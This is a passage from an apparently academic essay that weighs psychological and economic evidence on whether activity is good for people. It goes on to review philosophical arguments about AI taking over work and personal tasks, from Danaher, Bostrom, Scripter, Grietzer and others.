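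Surveys are most useful for checking philosophers' claims about what everybody thinks. Nozick's argument looks weaker because many people would stay in a machine, or send Boris to one. Surveys are much less useful for testing the claim that activity is good for people whatever they think.

### Paying to keep control

Economists have measured how much money people give up to control a result themselves. Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, let participants bet either on themselves or on a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. To account for overconfidence, they separately asked each participant how likely they and their partner were to be right. Going by those estimates, participants who wanted only to maximise their earnings would have bet on themselves 56.4 per cent of the time. They did so 64.9 per cent of the time, and the average participant gave up between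 8 and 15 per cent of their expected earnings from the bets to do it.

Because the comparison uses each person's own estimates, someone who overrates their general knowledge doesn't distort it. People who privately rated themselves higher than the estimates they gave would. The comparison also doesn't account for the fact that winning by one's own answer is more fun than winning by a stranger's, and a hedonist would expect people to pay for that fun.

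*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, by Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), describes a more elaborate experiment with the same aim. One participant, the principal, could choose a project and how much costly effort to put into it, or could leave both choices to another participant, the agent. More effort meant a better chance of success, and everyone knew the odds. The principal stated the minimum effort the agent would have to make for handing over the decision to be worthwhile. At that level, keeping control and giving it up should have been equally attractive to the principal.

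The principals later put a cash value on the same two gambles, presented as plain lotteries in which nobody decided anything. On average, they valued the gamble they would have faced after delegating about 17 per cent more highly than the one they would have faced by keeping control. They had therefore required a better gamble before they would let someone else decide.

Overconfidence can hardly explain this, because the odds did not depend on anybody's talent, and risk aversion can't, because the lotteries carried the same risks. But the principals may have disliked being in another person's power more than they liked deciding. Someone with that dislike might be happy to leave the choice to a coin. The principals also did very little, since they only chose a project and a number. The experiment is good evidence that people value having the right to decide, but people can value that without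 wanting to do the work themselves, as when someone wants the final say on how a house looks but doesn't want to help build it.

### Storage boxes and origami frogs

Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2012) found that people value things more when they have made them themselves. They called this "the IKEA effect" after the furniture company whose customers assemble their purchases at home. In one experiment, some participants assembled a plain IKEA storage box and others inspected one that was already assembled. The builders bid an average of 78 cents to keep their box, while the others bid 48 cents. In another, people folded origami frogs and cranes. They offered about 23 cents for their own creations, nearly as much as people offered for origami by experts. Other people offered only 5 cents for the participants' creations.

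The builders did not choose to build, however, so their bids measure how much they liked the box once they had made it, not whether they would rather have received a finished one. Given Aristotle's remark about poets who dote on their poems, we would expect people to like what they have made. Builders may also feel competent and want a reminder of it, or they may have noticed good points in the box while assembling it. The frogs make the last explanation less likely, because it is hard to believe that close study would reveal hidden merits in a beginner's origami.

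Norton and colleagues also stopped some builders two steps before the end. These builders bid 59 cents for their boxes, while those who finished bid $1.46. The unfinished boxes were less useful, but they needed only two more steps. The result fits the view of philosophers such as Theunissen, who think success is a large part of what makes activity worthwhile, better than the view that trying is worth as much as succeeding. Pride would produce the same pattern, since few people are proud of an unfinished box.

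### Walking for chocolate

Hsee, Yang and Wang (2010, *Idleness Aversion and the Need for Justifiable Busyness*) gave 98 students a fifteen-minute gap between two questionnaires. The students could hand in the first one nearby and wait, or fill the time by walking to a more distant place and back, and they received a chocolate at either place. When both places offered the same kind of chocolate, 32 per cent of the students walked, compared with 59 per cent when the kinds differed. The researchers varied which kind was at which place, so a preference for one kind can't explain the rise, and most of the extra walkers seem to have wanted an excuse to keep busy.

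The people who kept busy reported feeling happier than those who waited, even when they had no choice about being busy. So the students who sat and waited may have misjudged what they would enjoy.

A hedonist can explain all of this by saying that waiting is boring and that people underestimate how boring it is. If doing something is plainly better than doing nothing, as the activity view holds, it is harder to explain why two thirds of the first group stayed where they were. Defenders of the view could reply that a walk with no purpose is hardly an activity in their sense, since even a game needs a goal. Getting a different chocolate gives the walk at least a minimal goal.

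People will do unpleasant things to escape boredom. In *Just think* (2014), Timothy Wilson and colleagues left people alone with their thoughts for fifteen minutes, with a button that gave them an electric shock. All of them had said earlier that they would pay to avoid that shock, but 12 of the 18 men and 6 of the 24 women pressed the button. Nicholas Buttrick and colleagues later repeated another part of this research with 2,557 people in eleven countries. In every country, people enjoyed ordinary solitary activities more than trying to think pleasant thoughts. Those activities included watching television, and many people who can't bear being alone with their thoughts would be content to receive something interesting. These experiments are therefore better evidence that people want to be occupied than that they want to do things themselves.

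### Rats, pigeons and cats

Animals sometimes work for food when the same food is freely available beside them, which psychologists call "contrafreeloading". Glen Jensen described it in 1963, after giving about 200 rats a choice between pellets in a dish and pellets they could earn by pressing a bar. Many kept pressing the bar. Since rats have no beliefs about the value of work, the finding might suggest that a taste for doing things is older than human culture.

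Habit explains part of it, since the rats that had earned more pellets before the test pressed more during it. Learning may explain more. In a 1997 review, Inglis, Forkman and Lazarus (a different Inglis) argued that animals work at a food source to find out about it, in case the free supply runs out. Animals do less of this when they are hungry or the work is hard, which fits that explanation. If so, the work has instrumental value, whether or not the animal knows it.

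Cats are much less willing to work for food. When Delgado, Han and Bain (2022) gave 17 pet cats a food puzzle and an open tray, the cats ate more from the tray.

In a related study, Clement and colleagues reported in 2000 that pigeons preferred a coloured light that had followed twenty pecks to one that had followed a single peck, though both led to the same food. Vasconcelos, Urcuioli and Lionello-DeNolf reported in 2007 that they could not replicate this result in a series of experiments. Clement and colleagues called the preference a "work ethic" and suggested that the light was more welcome because it came after something tiresome. A hedonist would gladly accept this explanation, since it appeals to relief.

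Even a reliable preference for earned food would be hard to interpret, because a rat can't report whether it presses the bar for the sake of pressing or because pressing feels good.

### Keeping both the feeling and the result equal

It is hard to change who acted while keeping both the feelings and the results the same. The economists kept the money equal, or adjusted for it, but couldn't stop people from enjoying control. Norton and colleagues used the same boxes for everyone, but only the builders could be proud of them. Rowland kept Boris's happiness constant but took away his real friends as well as his real decisions.

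A survey could keep both equal by using the case of the woman who doesn't know whether she or her sister translated the poem in her desk. Participants could say whether it would be better for her to have done the work, or choose "it makes no difference." To address the worry about free extras, the researchers could then add a dull evening to the history in which she did the translating, then a dull week, then a dull month, and see when people changed their minds.

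The answers would give a rough measure of how much people value activity, like the 6 that the climber gives to climbing. A hedonist could still say that anyone who accepted even one dull evening was mistaken about the woman's good. But the hedonist could no longer attribute the mistake to boredom, pride or the fun of winning, because the woman would feel each of them equally in both histories.

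## People whose needs are met without work

Some people already live without paid work, or could if they wanted to. In a September 2026 review, Chan and colleagues at Google DeepMind examined what such lives suggest about people's well-being if AI took over most jobs. The review covers retirees, lottery winners, unemployed people, people who live on a spouse's income, and citizens of the Gulf states whose governments gave them jobs.

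Chan and colleagues conclude that whether these people do well or badly depends largely on whether they chose not to work, whether they get the non-financial benefits of a job elsewhere, and what their society expects of them and does to support them.

These lives show what happens when people don't have to earn what they need, but those people may still be active. An unemployed father who looks after two children may be busier than he was at the office, and someone with a job may do very little at work.

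### A good day and a disappointing life

Losing a job lowers people's life satisfaction and harms their mental health by more than the lost income can explain. Chan and colleagues describe a Danish study of plant closures in which mortality among workers who lost their jobs was 79 per cent higher that year and still 11 per cent higher twenty years later. Denmark has a generous welfare state, so poverty is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

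Everyday mood often declines much less. For *Dissatisfied with Life, but Having a Good Day*, Knabe, Rätzel and colleagues (2009) interviewed 366 full-time workers and 348 long-term unemployed people in Berlin and Magdeburg. Each person divided the previous day into episodes and rated four pleasant and four unpleasant feelings in each, from 0 to 10. The researchers subtracted the average unpleasant rating from the average pleasant one and weighted each episode by its length.

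| | Employed | Unemployed |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with life, out of 10 | 7.1 | 4.6 |
| Mood, all days | 4.23 | 4.24 |
| Mood, weekdays | 4.00 | 4.14 |
| Mood, Sundays | 5.58 | 4.68 |

The unemployed felt worse than the workers during most of the same activities, including meals and television. If the workers had kept their timetable but felt as the unemployed did during activities other than work, their mood score would have fallen by 0.45. But work was among the least pleasant parts of the workers' day, and the unemployed spent those hours on things they liked better, which made up the difference. On Sundays, when most workers were free too, the workers scored higher, although only about 60 people in each group described a Sunday.

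Only about 15 per cent of the unemployed people the interviewers approached took part, and they may have been unusually cheerful. However, Dolan, Kudrna and Stone (2016), in *The Measure Matters*, found much the same in the diaries of about 21,700 US residents. On a ladder from 0 (the worst possible life) to 10 (the best), unemployed people placed their lives about three quarters of a step lower than employed people did. But they were just as happy during the day, had no more negative feelings, and found what they were doing just as meaningful. Hoang and Knabe found that unemployed people enjoyed their waking day slightly more on average than employed people did.

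Not all the evidence on mood agrees. Dolan and colleagues point out that a review of studies that followed people over time found lasting harm to everyday feelings as well.

### Mood, satisfaction and experientialism

A hedonist who trusts the German diaries has to say that the unemployed people were doing as well as the workers, at least on the days they described. The unemployed people seem to disagree, since they rated their satisfaction with life at only 4.6 out of 10. This looks like an objection to hedonism that doesn't depend on thought experiments about tanks or machines.

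The hedonist can reply that asking people about their life as a whole makes them think about the job they lack and exaggerate its importance, an effect psychologists call a "focusing illusion". This may explain part of the gap, but the unemployed people also enjoyed their lunch less than the workers did, so their situation seems to have affected them even when nobody was asking about it.

Experientialists who are not hedonists can also reply that eight ratings of mood leave out much of what an experience is like, including the sense of accomplishment that Kraut counts as part of well-being. Two people could be equally cheerful while one had a much richer day. The American ratings of meaning are only weak evidence against this explanation, because each person rated at most three activities and could find all three meaningful while feeling that they were making no progress in life.

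Even if the gap is a problem for hedonism, it doesn't particularly support the activity view. People judge their lives against what they hoped for, which may be a decent income or their neighbours' respect. A desire theorist can say that these people wanted a job and didn't have one. When Knabe and colleagues adjusted for income, health, education and other differences, the gap in life satisfaction fell from about 2.5 points to 1.25, so roughly half of it may have had little to do with unemployment itself.

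### Becoming a pensioner

Researchers can learn more about the remaining gap from people who go straight from unemployment to retirement, because they have no job before or after. *Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2011) tracks such people using a yearly German survey of the same households from 1984 to 2009. The average life satisfaction of 696 long-term unemployed people rose from 6.12 to 6.47 when they retired. People who retired from jobs stayed at about 7.2, although their days must have changed far more.

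Hetschko and colleagues explain the rise by a social norm. Most people think that healthy adults of working age should have a job, but don't expect pensioners to have one, so an unemployed person who retires no longer falls short of the norm. A British study in the review fits this explanation. It found that unemployment harms people's mental well-being less when their partner, the other adults in their household or many people in their region are also out of work.

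The German retirees' household income, adjusted for household size, rose by 6.2 per cent on average, although Chan and colleagues say that the retirees' income and daily routine hardly changed. After adjusting for the rise in income and other changes, Hetschko and colleagues still found a clear gain for men, but among women only for those who had also been unemployed earlier in life. They left out retirees who still meant to go back to work, who may have been less pleased to retire. However, a wider European study in the review found that depression fell by 23 per cent when people passed their country's early retirement age, with no significant rise in state payments or social activities.

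If unemployed people were dissatisfied because they did too little, retiring should have helped them only if it led them to do more. Some may have taken up hobbies that would have looked frivolous while they were supposed to be job-hunting, but the simpler explanation is that they no longer had to be ashamed of being out of work. That weakens one argument for the activity view, which is that the misery of unemployment shows how badly people need to be productive. Someone who holds the view can still say that an idle pensioner is missing something good, but pensioners' satisfaction isn't evidence for it.

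### Choosing to stop

Most people who retire do well. Chan and colleagues report that more than 90 per cent of American retirees are satisfied with their lives. In one study that followed people through retirement, well-being hardly changed for about 70 per cent, dipped and then recovered for about 25 per cent, and improved steadily for about 5 per cent. The researcher found no group whose well-being fell permanently, but the samples included only people who lived at least about eight years after retiring.

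Between 20 and 30 per cent of retirees feel they were forced to stop working, for example by illness, redundancy or having to care for someone. They have worse physical and mental well-being than voluntary retirees, even after researchers adjust for health and income. These adjustments are rarely complete, and an illness that ends a career may also prevent gardening and travel.

Mothers show the importance of choice more clearly. One study found that those who stayed at home but wanted a job were the worst adjusted, worse even than those who worked mainly because they needed the money and would rather have been at home. Looking after small children is hard work, so the unhappiest mothers were busy, but not with what they wanted to do.

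A desire theorist would expect all this, and so would a hedonist, since people dislike being made to do things. A defender of activity might add that choosing to retire is itself an exercise of a person's powers, but one decision can't account for much of the activity in a retirement that may last thirty years. Perhaps more importantly, many people who retire willingly do so to spend time with family or pursue an interest. They have usually exchanged one activity for another, so their contentment doesn't show that people can do without activity.

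Retirement can also do harm that a satisfaction survey might miss. The economists Susann Rohwedder and Robert Willis used differences between countries' pension rules to estimate that retiring early causes a significant drop in cognitive ability. Later studies in the US and the UK confirmed this. A retiree with a worse memory may be as cheerful as before. A hedonist would regret the memory loss only if it led to unhappiness later, but Slepnev would regret it in any case, because he wants to go on using his own mind.

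### Lottery winners who keep their jobs

A big lottery win removes the most obvious reason for working but leaves the person free to continue. In the American and Swedish studies that Chan and colleagues discuss, between 85 and 89 per cent of winners kept working. The average prize ranged from just under $400,000 in the Swedish study to $7.2 million in one of the American studies. In that American study, the winners who kept working had won an average of $5.2 million.

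This is surprising if the German diaries are a good guide to how work feels. The workers in Berlin and Magdeburg rated their satisfaction at 6.7 out of 10 during work, 7.3 while watching television, and 8.6 during hobbies and sport. Yet most winners who could afford to give up their jobs for their hobbies didn't. Perhaps they misjudged what they would enjoy, or wanted something from work besides enjoyment.

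Winners may also have less interesting reasons to keep working. A prize of $400,000 will not support most people for thirty years, and a few huge jackpots can raise the average prize far above what most winners receive. Winners were more likely to stay if work was central to their identity or if their job was psychologically rewarding, so those who stayed may have had more pleasant work than most people. The norm that troubled the unemployed Germans presumably affects millionaires as well. To find out whether winners value the work itself, someone would have to offer them the same title, colleagues and respect while a machine did the job.

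Many winners did want to work less. Some in Sweden took unpaid leave for a few weeks at a time or reduced their hours. Over their lifetimes, winners spend about 11 per cent of their unearned income on extra leisure. Someone with a mixed view of what is good might well do the same.

### Income from the state or a spouse

In 2001, most Gulf states employed more than 60 per cent of their working citizens in the public sector, and the United Arab Emirates employed about 90 per cent. These jobs offered security, higher pay and a lighter workload. Chan and colleagues report that public employees in Arab countries are happier and more satisfied with life than private-sector employees, and that many young people in the Gulf have preferred to stay unemployed while waiting for a government job.

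A job that exists partly to give its holder an income mixes working and receiving, and these employees seem content with that. But the comparison is with people in private jobs, not with people without jobs, and the better pay could explain the result. The result shows only that people can be happy in undemanding work. Bradford would presumably say that such work contains little achievement, however happy the employees are.

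People who depend on a provider are in trouble if the provider can no longer pay or no longer wants to. After oil prices collapsed in 2014, Gulf governments tried to move citizens into private jobs and cut subsidies on necessities, and often met protests with repression. Depending on a spouse carries a similar risk. Women with their own earnings find it easier to leave an unhappy marriage. When couples divorce after fifty, the woman's standard of living falls by 45 per cent on average and the man's by 21 per cent. Husbands who depend entirely on their wives' income are more distressed than those who earn about half the household's money.

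These are reasons to keep some means of supporting oneself, whether or not one likes using it. They would be much weaker if nobody could take the income away. Receiving support can also protect people. Plant closures raised depression almost four times as much among American workers as among European workers, who have stronger safety nets. Different attitudes to work may also explain some of that gap.

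Chan and colleagues argue that a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, would be valuable but far from sufficient if AI replaced most jobs, partly because it could leave people dependent on whoever paid it. But they did not review the trials of such payments.

### What a job provides besides money

The psychologist Marie Jahoda argued that employment also gives people a timetable, company, status, regular activity and a share in a common purpose. Her critic David Fryer thought that unemployed people suffer mainly because lack of money leaves them unable to plan their lives. A study of unemployed Australians partly supported both accounts. Money worries best predicted how people felt, and status, a timetable and common purpose also mattered. Company and regular activity did not, which is some evidence against the idea that being busy is what people miss. But Jahoda's "regular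 activity" may include any way of filling the day, and the activity view requires more than that.

People can get many of these benefits elsewhere. Older people who volunteer tend to have better health, more satisfaction with life and a stronger sense of purpose, and an hour or two a week seems to be enough. Healthy and sociable people may be more likely to volunteer, so volunteering may not cause the whole difference. Volunteers who feel appreciated benefit more, which suggests that the benefits come partly from other people's gratitude.

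Activity is not always more pleasant than passivity. The German workers were most satisfied at concerts and other cultural events (9.3 out of 10), though very few had attended one the day before. Housework scored 6.5, below television. Based on these diaries, a hedonist would recommend more sport and volunteering, but also more concerts and less housework.

The findings on volunteering give defenders of activity evidence only of its instrumental value, because none of these studies compares volunteers with people who got the same health, company and gratitude without doing anything to get them.

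## Arguments about AI that does things for people

Much of the debate about AI concerns systems that malfunction or that people use to do harm, but several philosophers have asked whether people would lose something even if AI were safe, capable and well-meaning. Retired people, for example, can take up gardening because nobody else is going to do it for them. A machine that could do their old jobs might also plant the beans, choose their next book and write to their friends.

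### Danaher's crisis of moral patiency

One starting point for Danaher's *The Rise of the Robots and the Crisis of Moral Patiency* is the Pixar film *Wall-E*, in which people live on a spaceship where kindly robots do everything. They have grown fat, and ride around on motorised chairs with an endless supply of junk food and entertainment. Danaher regards the film as satire, but thinks a serious argument can be made for a similar conclusion.

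As he uses the terms, a moral agent can understand moral rules, act on them and take responsibility for the result. A moral patient is a being that others can harm or benefit but that doesn't set and pursue moral goals of its own. A baby is a patient and not yet an agent, while most adults are both. Danaher accepts that robots can't take away anyone's status as an agent. But he thinks people can use their agency more or less, and that it may waste away like a muscle if they don't use it. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

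1. Anything that suppresses people's moral agency and makes them more like patients threatens some of the values on which our civilisation rests.
2. There is good reason to expect trends in AI and robotics to do this.
3. There is therefore good reason to think that these trends threaten those values.

Danaher supports the first premise with the history of ethics and politics. Philosophers since the Greeks have thought that living well means developing traits such as courage and honesty, which are traits of agents. Liberal states limit coercion because they regard their citizens as capable of running their own lives. And much moral progress has come from recognising the agency of people who had been treated as if they had none, such as slaves and women.

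The point about liberal states is weaker than it looks, because a society could respect an ability that its members seldom used. People have a right to refuse surgery because they can decide for themselves, and they keep that right even if they always follow their doctor's advice. Danaher could reply that people who never use their rights may not notice when someone takes them away. That is plausible, but it makes agency valuable as a safeguard, not for its own sake.

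To defend the second premise, Danaher divides agency into four capacities: sensing, processing information, acting and learning. Machines can assist with each of these or take it over. An ordinary car adds to its driver's agency by taking them farther than they could walk. Cruise control takes over a small part of the driving, and a car without a steering wheel takes over all of it. Danaher doesn't think it would matter much if people lost only driving, since they could use these capacities elsewhere. His argument therefore depends on AI closing off most of the alternatives as well.

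He thinks three trends could do this together. Machines may take over most jobs, and people would lose a common way of helping others and providing for a family. Danaher admits that work makes many people miserable, and that losing it could free them for something more important, such as politics. But governments increasingly rely on algorithms too. An official who refuses someone's benefits because a program has flagged a possible fraud, without understanding why, is little more than a "rubber stamp". In private life, apps already match people with partners and prompt them to exercise, and AI assistants may take over more and more personal decisions.

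Danaher also calls a basic income "agency-denying" in some ways, because people would receive their money instead of earning it. This seems hasty, since most pensioners receive their income without working for it, and many of them lead active lives. Someone with a secure income can also exercise agency by leaving a bad employer or training for a new career, which a poorer person may not be able to afford.

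Danaher considered writing about activity and passivity instead, but decided that those words would leave out the connection with moral responsibility. The difference matters because a couple who spend every day playing bridge could satisfy the activity view while doing little of what Danaher fears people will stop doing.

### Whether people would give in

Berman Chan (2020), in *The rise of artificial intelligence and the crisis of moral passivity*, objects that Danaher relies on two undefended assumptions. One is that the machines will be friendly, or at least neutral. Robots that could replace every worker could also replace soldiers and police officers. If these robots turned on people, the survivors would have to fight back, which would take a great deal of agency.

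The other assumption is that most people will rely too much on AI in their private lives. Chan accepts that the temptation exists but says Danaher hasn't shown that most people will yield to it. Many people might refuse an assistant that made nearly all their decisions because it would be so intrusive. Chan's evidence is Nozick's experience machine, which many readers say they would refuse because they want to live their own lives. Chan concedes that people who mean to resist may later give in, but leaves it to Danaher to show that they will.

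Chan is right about the burden of proof, but the experience machine is poor evidence about assistants. Surveys of what people would choose have given very mixed results. Nozick also asks his readers to make one dramatic decision, about floating in a tank, while a person with an assistant makes hundreds of small ones, about a route, a birthday present or the wording of an apology. Handing over each of these may be sensible, and the person may never have to decide whether to hand over all of them. How people actually use AI is better evidence than either philosopher offers.

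Temptation also has little to do with two of Danaher's three trends. An employer decides whether to automate a job, and a government decides whether to use an algorithm, often without asking the people affected. Danaher thinks that profit and efficiency drive these decisions and that individuals have little control over them. He still hopes that his warning will help prevent what it predicts.

### Achievement gaps

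In 2021 Danaher and Sven Nyholm made a narrower argument about paid work. According to Scripter's *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered* (2024), they draw on Bradford's work to list four things that affect how much a person has achieved: the value of what they produced, how far they caused it, how much effort or sacrifice it took, and whether they did it voluntarily. Automation tends to reduce the first three. An "achievement gap" appears where a worker used to achieve something and a machine now does it.

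The loss depends partly on what the worker does afterwards. Some people supervise the machines, some maintain them, and some follow their instructions. Danaher and Nyholm's example of the last group is a warehouse worker who collects goods along a route an algorithm has planned. Scripter doubts that choosing a route through a warehouse was ever much of an achievement, and thinks this worker lacks autonomy rather than achievement. That seems right, since the worker would have the same complaint about a human manager who planned every step.

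Scripter's main objection is that a gap in one place may come with gains elsewhere. If an AI system diagnoses diseases as accurately as the best specialists, those specialists lose an achievement, but a rural doctor can save patients who would have died. Scripter calls this "achievement spread". Doctors who spend less time on diagnosis can also spend more on surgery or on explaining a treatment, which Scripter calls an "achievement swap". An economist told Scripter that statistical software had similarly taken over very difficult calculations, and that economists now spend that time designing better models, which is also difficult but more enjoyable.

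Scripter tests this reply with an imaginary healer who can cure any illness by touch. Since her cures take no effort, they are hardly achievements. A company then copies her gift so that anyone can heal this way. Scripter concedes that healing may then no longer be an achievement for anybody, but argues that medicine won't become so easy in the near or middle term, because a doctor's job includes many other difficult tasks.

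So Scripter's reply works only while people still have other difficult and useful things to do. If AI can also operate on patients, explain things to them and console them, the doctor will have no such work left to move to.

### Bostrom's solved world

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines that all human effort has become as unnecessary as the doctor's. He divides the problem into two parts, which Hammerton explains in his review. One part, "shallow redundancy", is the loss of jobs. Bostrom thinks people could cope with this by developing a culture of leisure that taught them to enjoy activities such as art, sport, conversation and spending time in nature.

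"Deep redundancy" would affect leisure as well. Many people run to get fit, but tiny robots could condition their muscles while they slept. People who study a language could instead have a machine edit it into their brains. Parents might not even be needed to bring up children. In a passage Cuthbertson quotes in *AI and the meaning of life*, Bostrom suggests that a machine might be so good at parenting that parents would slightly harm a child by doing some of it themselves.

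In the Clearer Thinking interview *The path to utopia* (2024), Bostrom compares practical needs to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts together. People get up because they have to earn the rent, and brush their teeth to keep them from rotting. He wonders whether people without such needs would become "contented pleasure blobs", which, unlike Slepnev's blob, would have minds and feel wonderful.

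Bostrom says that their pleasure might be the single most important thing in utopia, and that people who look down on it might change their minds if they tried it. He also thinks that getting rid of the bad things in human and animal lives might be reason enough to want such a world. His remedies for the loss of purpose would add to these benefits.

Bostrom first adds richer experience, so that people take their pleasure in beauty or in understanding something true. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, quotes Bostrom's more modest suggestion that a person's 162,330th cup of tea may be as good as one they drank a century earlier. Tea is a better example of something worth repeating than the 162,329 table legs that Egan's carver had finished, because people drink tea for refreshment and comfort and don't expect it to teach them anything.

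The next addition is "artificial purpose", which is much the same as playing one of Suits's games. Someone whose goal is to climb Everest on foot can't ask a machine to achieve it for them. Such goals bring activity back into utopia, but some people will feel the purpose is fake because nothing depends on whether they succeed.

Bostrom therefore looks for purposes that people don't just invent for themselves. Suppose Ann cares about Ben's wishes, and Ben wants Ann to do something herself. Ann then has a real reason to do it, and no machine can do it for her. Alexander describes a version in which one person arranges to be sad unless another climbs Everest, and he finds it a little gimmicky. The problem is that the first person wants the climb only to give the second something to do. If Ben wants Ann to sing at his wedding because she is his oldest friend, he has a reason beyond giving her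 something to do, so his wish avoids this problem.

Traditions can work in the same way. A family that sent robots to perform its rituals would hardly be keeping them up. Bostrom also expects people to notice subtler values once they no longer have to attend to urgent ones. These might include honouring one's ancestors and giving one's own life a beautiful shape.

Alexander doubts that all of this would survive. If scientists could predict from a person's genes and training exactly how much they would lift next year, weightlifting competitions would lose most of their interest. Religious practice might suffer if people became clever enough to work out which religion, if any, was true. He prefers an idea that Bostrom mentions only briefly, of zones where the machines won't help. A climber who fell into a crevasse there could die. Alexander suggests agreeing on a safe word beforehand, in case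 the climber changes their mind and calls for help, and leaves open whether zones without one should be legal.

### Hammerton's criticisms

Hammerton admires much of the book but complains that Bostrom doesn't say how to weigh the different goods in a life. Bostrom suggests that immense pleasure and beauty could make up for a loss of meaning. Suppose utopia gives someone ten times as much pleasure but takes away every serious purpose they had. Nobody can say whether that person is better off without knowing how much the pleasure and the purposes are each worth. Anyone who holds a mixed view has this problem, but it is worse here because the amounts are so large.

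Hammerton's other main criticism is that Bostrom doesn't systematically defend his theory of meaning against its rivals, although Hammerton finds the theory plausible. According to the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, a meaningful life must be directed towards the good in a way that actually produces some value. People whose efforts are redundant can't meet that condition. Bostrom asks why it wouldn't be enough for them to love and appreciate the good things around them, and his theory allows for this.

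Someone who holds the activity view need not agree with Metz, since listening closely to music is an activity even though it produces nothing. A life of appreciation would lack the kind of activity that makes a difference to somebody else.

Hammerton also thinks many readers will wonder why they should worry about a world so far from their own. Bostrom answers that the extreme case helps people see what they value, like a particle accelerator that reveals what matter is made of. This is a good answer because removing every practical need leaves only final value to explain why anyone should do anything. Hammerton also thinks it is good, but complains that Bostrom never returns to it and that the book has no proper conclusion.

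### Grietzer on practices

Peli Grietzer's essay *After Orthogonality* (The Gradient, 2026) concerns what kind of AI could help people without displacing them. Grietzer thinks human flourishing consists at least partly of people's own reasoning and acting, as when friends talk honestly or a novelist revises a chapter. On this view, the goal of designing an AI to maximise flourishing rests on a misunderstanding, because flourishing is not a state that someone else can produce.

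Such activities don't divide neatly into means and ends. The novelist revises because they want a better book, not just for the sake of revising. But if every part of writing is only a means to something else, it is hard to say where the good of a writer's life is. Grietzer, drawing partly on MacIntyre, answers that each act belongs to a practice as a note belongs to a melody.

He sums up how people act within a practice with the formula "promote x x-ingly". A mathematician promotes mathematics by doing it well, and a kind person promotes kindness by being kind. His main example comes from the mathematician Terence Tao's writing on what makes mathematics good. Tao lists many separate qualities, such as elegance and rigour, but thinks the very best work also belongs to a larger story and leads to more good mathematics of many kinds. For example, a proof might matter most because it introduces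 a new method that other people go on to use.

If Tao is right, the work that most helps the future of mathematics will normally be the best work. Grietzer allows for exceptions. If a billionaire offered a hundred billion dollars to mathematical research on the condition that a brilliant mathematician do some long division by hand, the long division would help mathematics enormously without being good mathematics.

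Grietzer thinks the formula suits only practices in which acting well tends to lead to more acting well. His example is a government that tries to protect democracy with a secret police force, which it rewards for finding enemies of democracy. The force may grow until it distorts the government's aims, so promoting democracy undemocratically is likely to fail even by its own standard.

He also describes how a person or an AI could follow the formula when kindness now conflicts with kindness later. They would score each possible act for how kind it is and for how much kindness to expect from their own later acts, then add the two scores. Both scores have limits, and the limit on the second is tighter. Suppose, for example, that the first score runs from 0 to 10 and the second from 0 to 3. An act that scores 8 for kindness can then beat one that scores 9 if its second score is 2 points higher.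 But an act that scores 4 points lower for kindness can never win, because the second score can add at most 3. The rule forbids great cruelty for the sake of later kindness but permits small compromises. Applied to honesty, it would allow some small lies that the honest person in Hurley's example would refuse to tell.

### Helping without taking over

Practices depend on work that isn't part of them. Mathematicians need someone to build their offices, and athletes need doctors. Grietzer calls this work a "support practice" and thinks a theory of how AI should help people ought to be mainly about such practices. His best example is a good couples' therapist, whose work is closely involved with a couple's relationship but clearly distinct from it. The therapist might help the partners say what has hurt them, but would not apologise to one on the other's behalf.

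Grietzer admits that this leaves problems. An AI therapist devoted to one couple on Mars might strip the Earth for computing power to help them better. He proposes that any helper should also act carefully, kindly and honestly, whatever it is supporting. He also finds it hard to say which acts belong to a practice. Picking up a pen may be part of doing mathematics, but buying amphetamines to stay awake is more doubtful.

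The formula has a more serious limitation for anyone who hopes to protect human activity, because Tao's standard applies to the mathematics regardless of who produces it. If AI systems proved the deepest theorems and other AI systems built on them, mathematics could flourish by that standard without any human doing it. To keep a place for people, Grietzer needs his other claim, that human flourishing includes people's own rational activity. He considers that claim uncontroversial on reflection and sets hedonistic utilitarians aside at the start, so his essay gives a hedonist no new reason to accept it.

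The therapist is a useful model, however, for people who already value activity, because it shows that they don't have to refuse help. A piano teacher who corrects a pupil's fingering, for example, does something for the pupil but still leaves the playing to them.

### What delegation gives people

Defenders of activity tend to choose attractive examples, but much of what people have done throughout history is more like washing sheets by hand. Few people with washing machines want to go back to that. *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (2024), one of several works that make the same point about jobs, explains that automating dull tasks can make work more meaningful by leaving time for better ones.

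*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) replies to Gregory Conti, who fears that AI will destroy the achievements through which people develop their abilities and find a vocation. The essay argues that less compulsory work could give people more time for family, learning, art and public service. "Leisure does not guarantee a meaningful life," it adds, "but neither does economic necessity." A cleaner who has two jobs and no free evenings could become far more active if a machine did the cleaning and the cleaner kept the income.

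But AI doesn't take over only the dull parts of life. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares 417 occupations using estimates from 2013 and 2023 of how easily each could be automated. In the 2013 estimates, the jobs that were easiest to automate tended to be less satisfying. That pattern disappears in the 2023 estimates, which reflect what large language models can do. In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2026) found that AI may be especially able to do tasks that workers associate with happiness or a sense of agency. The argument from drudgery is therefore a good reason to hand over drudgery, but not everything that AI can do.

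Delegation can also let people do things they couldn't do before. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of opinions about AI risk, includes the optimistic argument that people who can't program can now create software. Someone who has wanted for years to make a game about their village can design it and leave the code to AI. Danaher's car without a steering wheel takes no driving away from a blind passenger, who can now visit a friend without asking for a lift. On the activity view, the new activity in cases like these is itself a reason to favour delegation.

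When lives are at stake, it usually matters little who does the work. Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, places "successful engagement with valuable pursuits" at the centre of well-being, so he clearly values activity. Yet he thinks that accuracy may be all that matters in diagnosing cancer, and that patients can be largely indifferent to whether a doctor or a machine provides it. But he thinks something would be lost if a robot judge decided prison sentences, even if it were less biased, because the decision would not come from a fellow citizen who could answer for it. His reason concerns what citizens owe one another, and doesn't depend on whether judging is good for the judge.

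### A tax return, a cure and a love letter

Three cases show where the four views of value agree and disagree about delegation. In each, the AI does the job at least as well as the person would.

| | Tax return | Cure | Love letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experientialism | Delegate, unless doing it is fun | Delegate | Delegate if both people will feel better for it |
| Outcome view | Delegate | Delegate | Depends on which outcome matters |
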